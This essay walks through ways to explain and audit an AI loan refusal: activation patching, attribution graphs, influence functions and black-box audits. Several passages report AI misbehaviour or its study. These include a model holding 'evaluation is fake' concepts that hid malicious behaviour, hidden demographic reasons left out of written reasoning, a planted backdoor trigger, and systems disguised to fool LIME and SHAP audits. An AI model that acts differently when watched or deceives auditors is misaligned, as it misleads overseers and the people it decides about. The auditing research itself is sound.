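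For the last step, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions within a chosen tolerance, and only if training has prepared the model for the states those interventions produce. If an intervention puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, its behavior may reveal little about how it handled Mara.

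### Probing and activation patching

Probing tests whether the activations contain particular information. The researcher collects activations from many files, labels each file (for example, by whether the applicant mentions a religion) and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The probe is often a single direction in the space of activations. The researcher then measures its accuracy on new files. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. A probe might detect 95% of the files that mention a choir even if those mentions never affect a decision.

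Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on a version of Mara's file without the missed payment and stores the activations, then runs it on her real file and replaces the activations at one place in the network with the stored ones. Suppose the margin, the raw score for "refuse" minus the raw score for "approve", is 2 on Mara's real file and −1 on the altered file. If the patch moves the margin from 2 to −0.4, it accounts for 2.4 of the 3-point difference, or 80%. Repeating this at other places shows where in the network the missed payment affects the verdict.

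The map depends on the comparison file, much as an attribution depends on the reference case. A patch can also carry over differences between the two files besides the one being studied. If the network has two routes for the same information, patching one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that that route was unused. A large effect shows only where the information matters, so the researcher still has to work out what the activations there represent.

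### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is an attempt to trace the steps behind one output token. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built the graph from a substitute model in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained up to 30 million features, few of them active at once, to imitate the parts of the network that process each token. They kept the original attention layers, which move information between tokens.

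The imitation is imperfect. For a small 18-layer model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. These were fairly hard cases, in which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms that correct the substitute's mistakes. They also freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of the corrections. Nobody can interpret the error terms or trace them back further. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest to error terms.

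The strength of a link is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. If "missed payment" has an activation of 3 and its connection to "credit risk" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to "credit risk". Freezing the attention lets a researcher treat the input to any feature as a sum of these contributions and see how much comes from each source.

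Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software prunes the graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, and counts anything pruned as an error. The table shows the trade-off for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
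|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person then labels the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and groups similar ones together. The labels can be wrong. In arithmetic, where the researchers could check every case, they had labeled one feature "a sum ending in 5" when it represented only "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

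### Testing the graph against the original model

The graph describes the substitute model, so its account of the original is a hypothesis until interventions support it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features instead, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the original model used the intermediate step.

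A medical example is closer to a decision about a person. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts that after an intervention, the model most recommended asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits its alternative diagnosis, a biliary disorder that the prompt also didn't mention.

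Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph predicted and the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later. The case studies were also fairly lenient tests, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. They often reversed a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero. This gives the feature a negative value that it never has in ordinary use, which is a weakness by the standard of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

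Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even those capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs often leave out steps that depend on attention, which the method takes as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A graph of Mara's refusal could have the same gap, leading back to the word "refuse" in the lender's instructions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of features and adding these explanations to the graphs.

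Tracing can also fail on unusual text. When a request for malware used scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. If the model rejected Mara because a "reliable borrower" feature was suppressed, the graph might not include that feature.

### How much tracing recovered in 2026

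Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, removed the need for a substitute model. They traced the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, and so avoided the errors that a substitute introduces. They measured how much of a behaviour a circuit (a chosen set of neurons) recovers by setting every neuron outside it to its average value:

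faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the difference between the raw scores of two answers, and m(nothing) is that difference when every neuron is set to its average value. If "refuse" led "approve" by 3 in the whole model, by 0.5 with all neurons averaged and by 2.5 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness would be (2.5 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5), or 80%. A second test sets the circuit's neurons to their average values and leaves everything else intact. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the lead should fall to 0.5.

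On a grammar task, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. This result is an average over many simple sentences and doesn't measure any single output. For the question about Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, and changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, though the researchers chose how strongly to change each one. The experiment confirms several steps of the computation but doesn't measure how much of it the 23 neurons recover.

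Labelling now takes less work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model name and group the features in graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the labelling model identified the intermediate state or country 97 times. Suppressing the features in that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic questions, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

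Two other methods from 2026 translate activations into words. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages over a thousand texts to estimate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it revealed concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, including "fake" and "fictional" when the model was being evaluated. Removing those concepts sometimes exposed hidden malicious behaviour, so they were affecting what the model did. The lens mainly detects concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

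Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) produce longer descriptions of activations in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. As Anthropic explains, one model turns an activation into text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards a close match. A close match means the text carries information about the activation, but a sentence in it could still be false, or true but irrelevant to the verdict.

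These readings are probably most useful to an investigator as leads. If "church" appeared while the model was processing Mara's finances, the investigator would have reason to delete the mention of the choir from her application and compare the verdicts. None of this work measures how much of a verdict on a long application a traced circuit can reproduce.

### An internal edit to hiring decisions

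The research closest to a deployed decision is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), in which language models decided whether to interview job applicants. The résumés were real, but the names were changed to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by less than two percentage points in four open models.

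The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no using Meta's company description. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

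Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but neither race nor gender ever appeared as a factor in its written reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the open models. Using a separate set of artificial cases, they averaged the activations for each of two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and took the difference as a direction, u. They also calculated the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation v with

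v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the activation's position along the direction. If the midpoint is 2 and a résumé's activation is at 5, the edit subtracts 3 along that direction and leaves the rest alone. The researchers did this for race and gender at every token and every layer.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, although the directions came from cases that stated race or implied it through names. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

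This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the direction changed the decisions. But the researchers found reasons missing from the written reasoning of commercial models, whose activations they couldn't edit, and made the successful edit in open models. The direction may also include other average differences between the groups. No employer used the decisions, and the models made them without detailed job descriptions.

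An investigator could test the edit on one applicant by running the same file many times with and without the edit. A clear difference in approval rates would suggest that something associated with race or gender affected that decision, even if experience was the only stated reason. The investigator should also try edits of the same size in random directions, because any disturbance might change a close decision.

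### Several circuits for the same decision

Even with full access to a network, a researcher may find more than one explanation that passes the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's internal causes and effects, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network. This resembles predictive multiplicity, except that the model and its decision are fixed and only the explanation varies.

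Suppose two neurons in the lender's model respond to Mara's missed payment, and either one is enough to cause a refusal. A circuit containing just one of them reproduces the refusal, so it would get a perfect score for faithfulness. But silencing either neuron alone doesn't change the decision, so a researcher who relied on that test would conclude that neither mattered.

One reply is to require more tests, and Méloux and colleagues themselves point to a framework that requires several complementary criteria. The second test that Arora and colleagues use would reject both one-neuron circuits, because the refusal survives when either neuron is silenced, and would accept the pair. That test wouldn't show what the neurons represent. They might respond to missed payments or to any bad entry on a credit report. Mara's file can't show which if it has only one bad entry, but a file with a court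 judgment and no missed payments could.

A more pragmatic reply is that an investigator doesn't always need a unique explanation. If every circuit that passes the tests uses the missed payment, the differences between the circuits don't matter to Mara. If some use her religion and others don't, the investigator can't yet draw a conclusion.

Some evidence also suggests that different methods agree on the main steps. Researchers found the "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute model and in Llama using ordinary neurons, and the six groups of neurons in Llama matched the earlier categories. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which categories to look for, and a question about a state capital has an obvious intermediate step, which a loan refusal may not have. Nobody can list every candidate explanation in a large model, so the amount of ambiguity is unknown.

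### Using internal evidence in a dispute

Interventions require access to the model's parameters or a vendor willing to run the tests. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. A lender that rents a larger commercial model can't run these tests itself, and neither can Mara.

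Labour is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Patel and colleagues estimate that the manual work takes a researcher one to two hours per graph, while their automated labelling costs about 3 to 61 cents. *ADAG* (2026) automates tracing, grouping and describing. Someone still has to judge the results. When Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs automatically and had a language model select the ten most promising, they found two of the ten interesting.

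Length is harder to deal with. The successful examples are mostly a sentence or two long, while Mara's file runs to pages. An attribution graph also explains only one token. If the model writes a page of reasoning before its verdict, a graph of the word "refuse" may lead mainly to the sentence before it, which already says her debts are too high. The investigator would have to trace that sentence too, and then whatever led to it.

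A successful trace may still not give Mara anything she can dispute. She can prove that a missed payment belongs to someone else, but she can't argue with a link of strength 1.5 between two features until someone translates it into a claim such as "the model treated one missed payment as a sign of unreliability". Even then, the graph can't show whether a lender should accept that inference, because that is a question about lending.

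Internal evidence would help her most if it contradicted the lender's letter, for instance by showing that suppressing features related to religion turned her refusal into an approval. Failing to find such features would help the lender much less. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is quite likely to miss a computation that matters for safety, and a small effect of religion on a loan would be at least as easy to miss.

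## Tracing the decision to training data

Mara loses eight points for a missed payment because of how past borrowers with missed payments repaid their loans. An investigator might ask which of those loans led to her refusal. The direct test is to delete one record from the training data, retrain the model and see how her score or decision changes. That change is the record's leave-one-out effect.

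A lender with a million old loans would need to refit its model a million times to test how each loan affected a decision. The influence function, a formula statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimates each loan's effect without refitting. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to apply it to modern machine-learning models.

### How the formula works

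Training searches for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training records. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts the known outcome of record z. The gradient of that loss, ∇L(z, θ), lists how fast it changes as each parameter changes, so it shows how strongly the record influences each parameter during training, and in which direction. Where the average loss is lowest, the gradients of the n records sum to zero.

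Deleting a record removes its pull on the parameters, which then shift until the remaining pulls balance again. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian, H, which describes how steeply the average loss curves around its lowest point. The flatter the loss is there, the further the parameters have to move to restore the balance, because the other records do less to hold them in place.

To turn this into a formula, Koh and Liang give record z a small extra weight, ε. If the parameters then shift by Δ, the pulls balance when, approximately,

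H Δ + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

which gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). Every record starts with a weight of 1/n, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the applicant's score, ∇s(θ), gives

change in score ≈ (1/n) × ∇s(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This first-order estimate extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change in weight to the effect of a full deletion.

### Ten past borrowers

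Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying as the share of ten similar past borrowers who repaid. Six repaid, so the estimate is 0.60. The lender approves the loan because the estimate is above its cut-off of 0.55.

This model has a single parameter, θ, which is the estimate itself. If the loss is ½(y − θ)², with y equal to 1 for borrowers who repaid and 0 for the others, the average loss is lowest at 0.60. The gradient for a borrower who repaid is 0.60 − 1 = −0.4, and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore predicts that deleting one such borrower changes the estimate by −0.4/10 = −0.04, to 0.56. Refitting the model gives 5/9, or 0.556, and the loan is approved at either value. The prediction is slightly off because removing one record in ten is not a tiny change.

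Deleting two borrowers who repaid gives 4/8, or 0.50, and flips the decision, although deleting any single record does not. Any two of the six borrowers who repaid would have this effect, which makes 15 possible pairs. The arithmetic gives no reason to name one pair rather than another as the cause of the approval.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest group of training records whose removal would flip a given prediction. Their method adds up the estimated effects of removing the most influential records until the total should be enough to move the prediction across the cut-off, then recalculates and looks for a smaller group. They tested it on models that classify short texts, retraining each model without the group to check whether the prediction flipped.

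The results varied widely between tasks. For one movie-review model, the method found a group in 78% of test cases, and nearly all of those predictions flipped. For graded essays, it found a group in only about 10% of cases. For one tweet model, it found a group in 90% of cases, but the prediction flipped in only 68% of all cases, so about a quarter of the groups failed. The average group size ranged from 134 to 569 records, depending on the task and model.

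In one case, the model wrongly classified a favourable movie review as negative, and deleting a single negative review from the training data corrected the error. The two reviews had little in common except that both mentioned sex and drugs. Yang and colleagues suggest that someone could dispute a decision by arguing that the records behind it are mislabelled or irrelevant. They tested only logistic regressions, for which the formula works well, and acknowledge that several distinct groups of records may each be enough to flip a prediction.

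A few training records can dominate a decision when little else in the data resembles the case. Koh and Liang built an example from the hospital records of 20,000 diabetes patients. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom returned to hospital within 30 days. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. A model trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many other children. The problem was not apparent from the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 inputs had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when they computed the influence of each training record on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

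### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. A neural network's loss usually has many low points, and developers often stop training before it reaches any of them. The loss may also be completely flat in some directions, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that the Hessian then has no inverse. To avoid this problem, researchers add a small number, λ, to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still concludes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

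Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between the formula and actual retraining into five parts. Two are errors of calculation, which come from the straight-line approximation and from shortcuts for inverting the Hessian. These turned out to be small. Most of the mismatch came from the other three:

- The formula starts from the finished model, while retraining starts afresh.
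- Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- Retraining a model that stopped early also changes it in ways unrelated to the deleted record.

According to Bae and colleagues, the formula gives a good answer to a different question. It approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function, the set of parameters that minimizes

average change in predictions − ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished parameters)²

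The first term penalizes changes to the finished model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a worse prediction for record z, and the third keeps the parameters near their current values. Together, they estimate how the finished model would change if someone partly removed the influence of record z and changed everything else as little as possible.

The table shows the correlation between the formula's estimates and three measured effects of deleting one training image, for networks that recognize handwritten digits.

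| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training of the finished model | Partial forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The researchers deleted only 20 images per network, so the individual figures in the first two columns are imprecise, but they show no sign of consistent agreement. The last column also makes the order of the records look more reliable than it is, because LeNet's rank correlation with partial forgetting was only 0.52. Koh and Liang earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network, but they measured the effect by continuing to train the finished model, and only for the 100 most influential images.

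Bae and colleagues consider partial forgetting good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled records. It is less useful for Mara, who wants to know what the lender would have decided if a record had never been in its files. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line approximation got much worse as they deleted more records, which matters because changing a decision often requires deleting a group of records.

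### Influence on a range of outcomes

Retraining can also change a decision when the data stay the same. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the model from each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. It defines a record's influence as the difference between the distributions of outcomes with and without that record in the training data.

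Deleting a record may shift the average score, or it may leave the average alone and make the scores more spread out. The Wasserstein distance captures both effects by measuring how far probability has to move to turn the distribution of scores with the record into the distribution without it. In a small artificial task, deleting one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Deleting another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain, and a method that compared only averages would not have detected that increase in uncertainty.

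Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions can approximate the shift in the distribution without assuming a single lowest point of the loss, provided training runs long enough and settles in a low point. They argue that leave-one-out tests are "not broken, just noisy". One record in a large dataset has a tiny effect, and random differences between training runs can easily hide it.

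Suppose that 64% of all refits refuse Mara with a certain old loan in the training data and 62% refuse her without it. An investigator would need about 9,100 refits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and would learn only that the loan raised her risk of refusal by two percentage points.

Researchers can reduce the noise by pairing training runs that start with the same parameters and process the data in the same order, apart from the deleted record. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making influence estimates practical for very large models, used this method with GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained the model once on all 1,024 passages of text and then 50 more times, leaving out a different passage each time, for a total of 2,550 runs.

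The rank correlation between the estimated and measured orders of the 50 deletions, averaged over 487 test passages, was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for an earlier method, LoGRA. At a correlation of 0.4, a method typically puts a little under two-thirds of pairs of records in the right order, compared with half by guessing. Some of the disagreement may be due to noise remaining in the measured effects. But the test used a tiny dataset and 50 paired runs per deletion, which are far more favourable conditions than an investigator is likely to have.

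Estimates look more useful for groups of records than for single ones. In a second experiment, with 232,585 training passages, the researchers deleted the 128 that LoRIF ranked as most helpful for a given test passage. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, rose by an average of 0.87. When they deleted the 128 lowest-ranked passages instead, it fell by 0.07. The experiment covered only ten test passages, but the contrast suggests the ranking is informative even when the position of any one record is unreliable.

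### Removing a property and looking for it

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence methods on training data whose effect they had checked by retraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on all the text and another with the sentences that carried the property removed. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether the influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly for those questions.

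The models were GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The table covers the models trained on the most text and shows the best result from any of three influence methods.

| Property | Share of the ten top-ranked sentences that carried it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
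| "The boy hurt himself" (reflexive pronouns) | up to 30% |
| Facts, in a general collection of texts | up to 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | up to 26% |

An ordinary keyword search did better than the best influence method on reflexive pronouns, where all ten of its top results had the property. It did equally well on questions and worse on the rest. For facts from Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top results from one influence method mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

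Some of these apparent misses may be real influences. A model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee", but the test would count the second sentence as a miss. Retraining confirmed that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but not which ones mattered. The researchers used a single random seed. Their figures come from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect version of it, and for reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", the correct sentence alone was not enough. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that treating influence scores as proof of responsibility could lead to "unwarranted blame".

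### Different methods, different questions

Two influence methods can rank the same records differently without either being wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (September 2026) that an influence score is meaningless until someone specifies which behaviour to measure, what to do to the record, and how the model would then be trained. For Mara, the behaviour could be her score or whether she reaches the cut-off. The investigator could delete a record or give it less weight, then refit the model from scratch or adjust the finished one.

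To separate the effects of these choices from approximation error, the researchers used a logistic regression whose loss has a single minimum, for which they could make the calculations accurately. Changing any of the three choices could change the ranking. For example, the ranking after one small adjustment to the model was almost uncorrelated with the ranking after full re-optimization.

The choice also matters in practice. The researchers mislabelled 20% of the images in a training set and used influence methods to find them. With a method called TracIn, 54% of the images ranked in the top tenth were mislabelled when it measured effects on the loss, compared with 83% when it measured effects on the raw score for the correct answer. For another method, LiSSA, the same switch reduced the figure from 65% to 49%.

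Many influence methods measure effects on loss by default, but calculating loss requires a known outcome. Mara's application has none, so an investigator would do better to measure effects on her score.

### What an inquiry can use

Influence methods are most useful for deciding which records to inspect. A record's self-influence is the estimated effect of training on that record on the model's prediction of the record's outcome. A high value suggests that the model predicts the record well only because it trained on it, which is typical of erroneous or unusual records. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) ranked a standard set of handwritten digits by self-influence and found that 16 of the top 20 were mislabelled or ambiguous. Koh and Liang deliberately mislabelled 10% of a set of emails and found the errors faster by checking emails in order of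 self-influence than by starting with those the model predicted worst.

An applicant has a much stronger argument if a record behind the decision is mislabelled than if deleting an accurate record would have changed the outcome, because the lender can defend relying on a true record but not a false one. Suppose five of another applicant's ten similar borrowers repaid, so the estimate is 0.50 and the lender refuses the loan. If one of the five defaults is a data-entry error, correcting it raises the estimate to 0.60 and reverses the refusal.

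Such cases will be rare because real lenders have far more data. If 6,000 of 10,000 similar borrowers had repaid, deleting one who repaid would lower the estimate of 0.60 by only 0.00004. Lowering the estimate below 0.55 would take 1,112 such deletions, which could be chosen in an enormous number of ways.

A claim about a whole batch of records is easier to establish. Li, Zhao and colleagues planted examples in a language model's training data so that a trigger would make it give wrong answers. The trigger worked 81% of the time. After they deleted the tenth of the data that TracIn ranked highest and retrained the model, it worked about 5% of the time. If a software fault had recorded thousands of repaid loans as defaults, Mara's lender could correct them, refit the model 100 times and compare the number of refusals with the original 64. A fall to 10 would show that the fault had made her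 refusal much more likely, even though no single loan had decided it.

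## Auditing decisions and explanations from outside

Mara's lender can refit its model or correct its old loan records because it holds both. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, a court's expert or a consumer group, has only the access that the lender grants or the law requires. The auditor also can't assume the lender is honest.

### What each level of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers material outside the model, such as training data, code, documentation and details of how the company uses the system. A slightly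 different division is more useful for a single decision like Mara's.

| What the auditor has | Questions it can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on any application the auditor submits | Does her file get the same result today? Which changes reverse it? | Whether today's model is the one that refused her |
| Explanations as well | Do her reasons fit the decisions other people got? | Whether the reasons describe the model |
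| The model's parameters | Does this model give her 24, and how? | Whether the lender used this model, and whether her data were true |
| Training data and code | Would refits refuse her too? Did faulty records make a refusal more likely? | What happened on the day |
| The decision record | Which inputs, version and cut-off did the lender use, and who saw the file? | Whether the record is true and complete |

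Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal a fault, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. With white-box access, an auditor could check whether a language model's activations contain any trace of an applicant's religion. Finding none would be stronger evidence that religion played no part than any number of matching decisions.

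*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. If deleting the mention of the choir from Mara's letter changes her approval rate over a hundred runs, the auditor has found an effect without seeing the model's parameters. If the rate stays the same, some other detail may still have mattered.

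The boundaries between these levels have moved since 2024. Decision models return probabilities as their ordinary output, though Casper and colleagues counted probabilities as grey-box information. Reasoning models also produce a chain of thought, which can reveal influences that the final answer leaves out, but vendors may not release it.

Companies worry that deeper access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run tests through an interface that never releases the parameters, or work on site at the company, as nuclear inspectors do. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one.

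### How a false explanation can look right

A lender can mislead Mara without stating a false number. It can cite either her debts or her missed payment, whichever is harder to dispute, then choose a reference case that ranks that input first. It can also calculate the explanation from a different model than the one it used to refuse her.

A more elaborate method exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP score altered copies of a case, many of which look nothing like real applications. For example, random noise might turn Mara's one missed payment into 1.4. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to tell real cases from altered copies. They used it to send real cases to a model that decided by race or sex alone, and anything that looked like a copy to a harmless model. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly described the harmless model, even though the discriminatory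 one decided the real cases.

When the attack targeted LIME, an irrelevant input the researchers invented replaced race as the top factor in the explanation of every COMPAS test case. In the German credit data, the size of the loan payments relative to income replaced sex in 91% of cases. The attack was less effective against SHAP, where it removed race from first place in 84% of COMPAS cases. The SHAP attack also changed some real decisions, since the disguised system made the same decision as the discriminatory model in only 91% of cases.

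An audit that checks only whether race ranks among the top attributions would often pass such a system. But the operator has to guess which method the auditor will use, because attacks built for LIME did not work against SHAP. The discrimination also remains in the decisions. If an auditor submits two realistic applications that differ only in race and the detector classifies both as real, the system will use the discriminatory model for both and the decisions will differ.

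### Comparing the reasons two people received

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a dishonest operator to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes. The operator makes a decision using a forbidden fact, then invents a model that uses only permitted facts and gives this person the same decision, and explains that model instead.

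For any one person, exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted facts give the required answer. Such a model therefore always exists, and an auditor can't detect the lie from a single explanation. But the operator invents a new model for each applicant, and these models can contradict each other.

Suppose a dishonest lender uses the same formula and cut-off as Mara's lender but secretly deducts ten points from anyone over 60.

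| | Ines, aged 64 | Tom, aged 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | 38 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 40 | 42 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 |
| Score from the formula | 34 | 33.8 |
| Secret deduction | −10 | 0 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Reason given | Debt ratio above 35 | Income above 35 and no missed payments |

Each reason is true of the applicant who received it, so neither could find fault with their own letter. But Tom's debt ratio is also above 35, and Ines also has an income above 35 and no missed payments. If the lender followed both rules, it would have to both refuse and approve each of them.

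The contradiction shows that the letters left something out, but not that the missing factor was age. The lender might have refitted its model between the two applications, or a loan officer might have overruled it. An honest lender could also produce contradictory letters by simplifying them too much. The auditor should therefore have both applications re-run on the same version of the model, then again with the ages swapped. The comparison also works only if the lender states its reasons as rules. "Your debt ratio counted against you" is compatible with any decision about Tom, and most attributions are no more specific.

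Finding a revealing pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data and gave test applicants other people's values for four attributes: employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex and marital status combined. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. If the tests are independent, an auditor needs 107 swaps of all four attributes to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one change, or 1,704 swaps of sex and marital status alone. The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance. A provider could also block anyone who sends that many queries.

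### How many explanations an audit needs

Applicants could pool their decision letters instead of submitting invented applications. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many letters this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and the range of cases it covers. The auditor receives a random sample of people's decisions and explanations, and estimates how often a rule gives a different result from the model in the cases that rule covers.

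To check a rule offered as an explanation, an auditor needs other people the rule covers. If the narrowest rule covers a share λ of all applicants, the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. For example, if a rule covers one applicant in 10,000, an auditor who wants to check it against 20 other people will need about 200,000 applicants.

Ranges can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs, d, increases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a case in which any explanation based on a weighted sum is either wrong for at least a sixth of its range or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that maximum is about one person in 1.2 billion. Real loan data may be much less difficult than this case, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations of small tables can be audited. Their results don't cover Shapley values, which have no defined range.

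Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. However, their calculation assumes that the auditor can't choose the cases. An auditor who can submit applications and wants to check only Mara's explanation could draw 59 realistic applications from the range that explanation covers. If its rule predicted every decision correctly, the 95% upper bound on the rule's error rate in that range would be just under 5%. This works only if the lender can't recognize the test applications, and it shows only that the rule matches the decisions, not that the model uses the same reasons.

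### Proofs that a sealed model did the calculation

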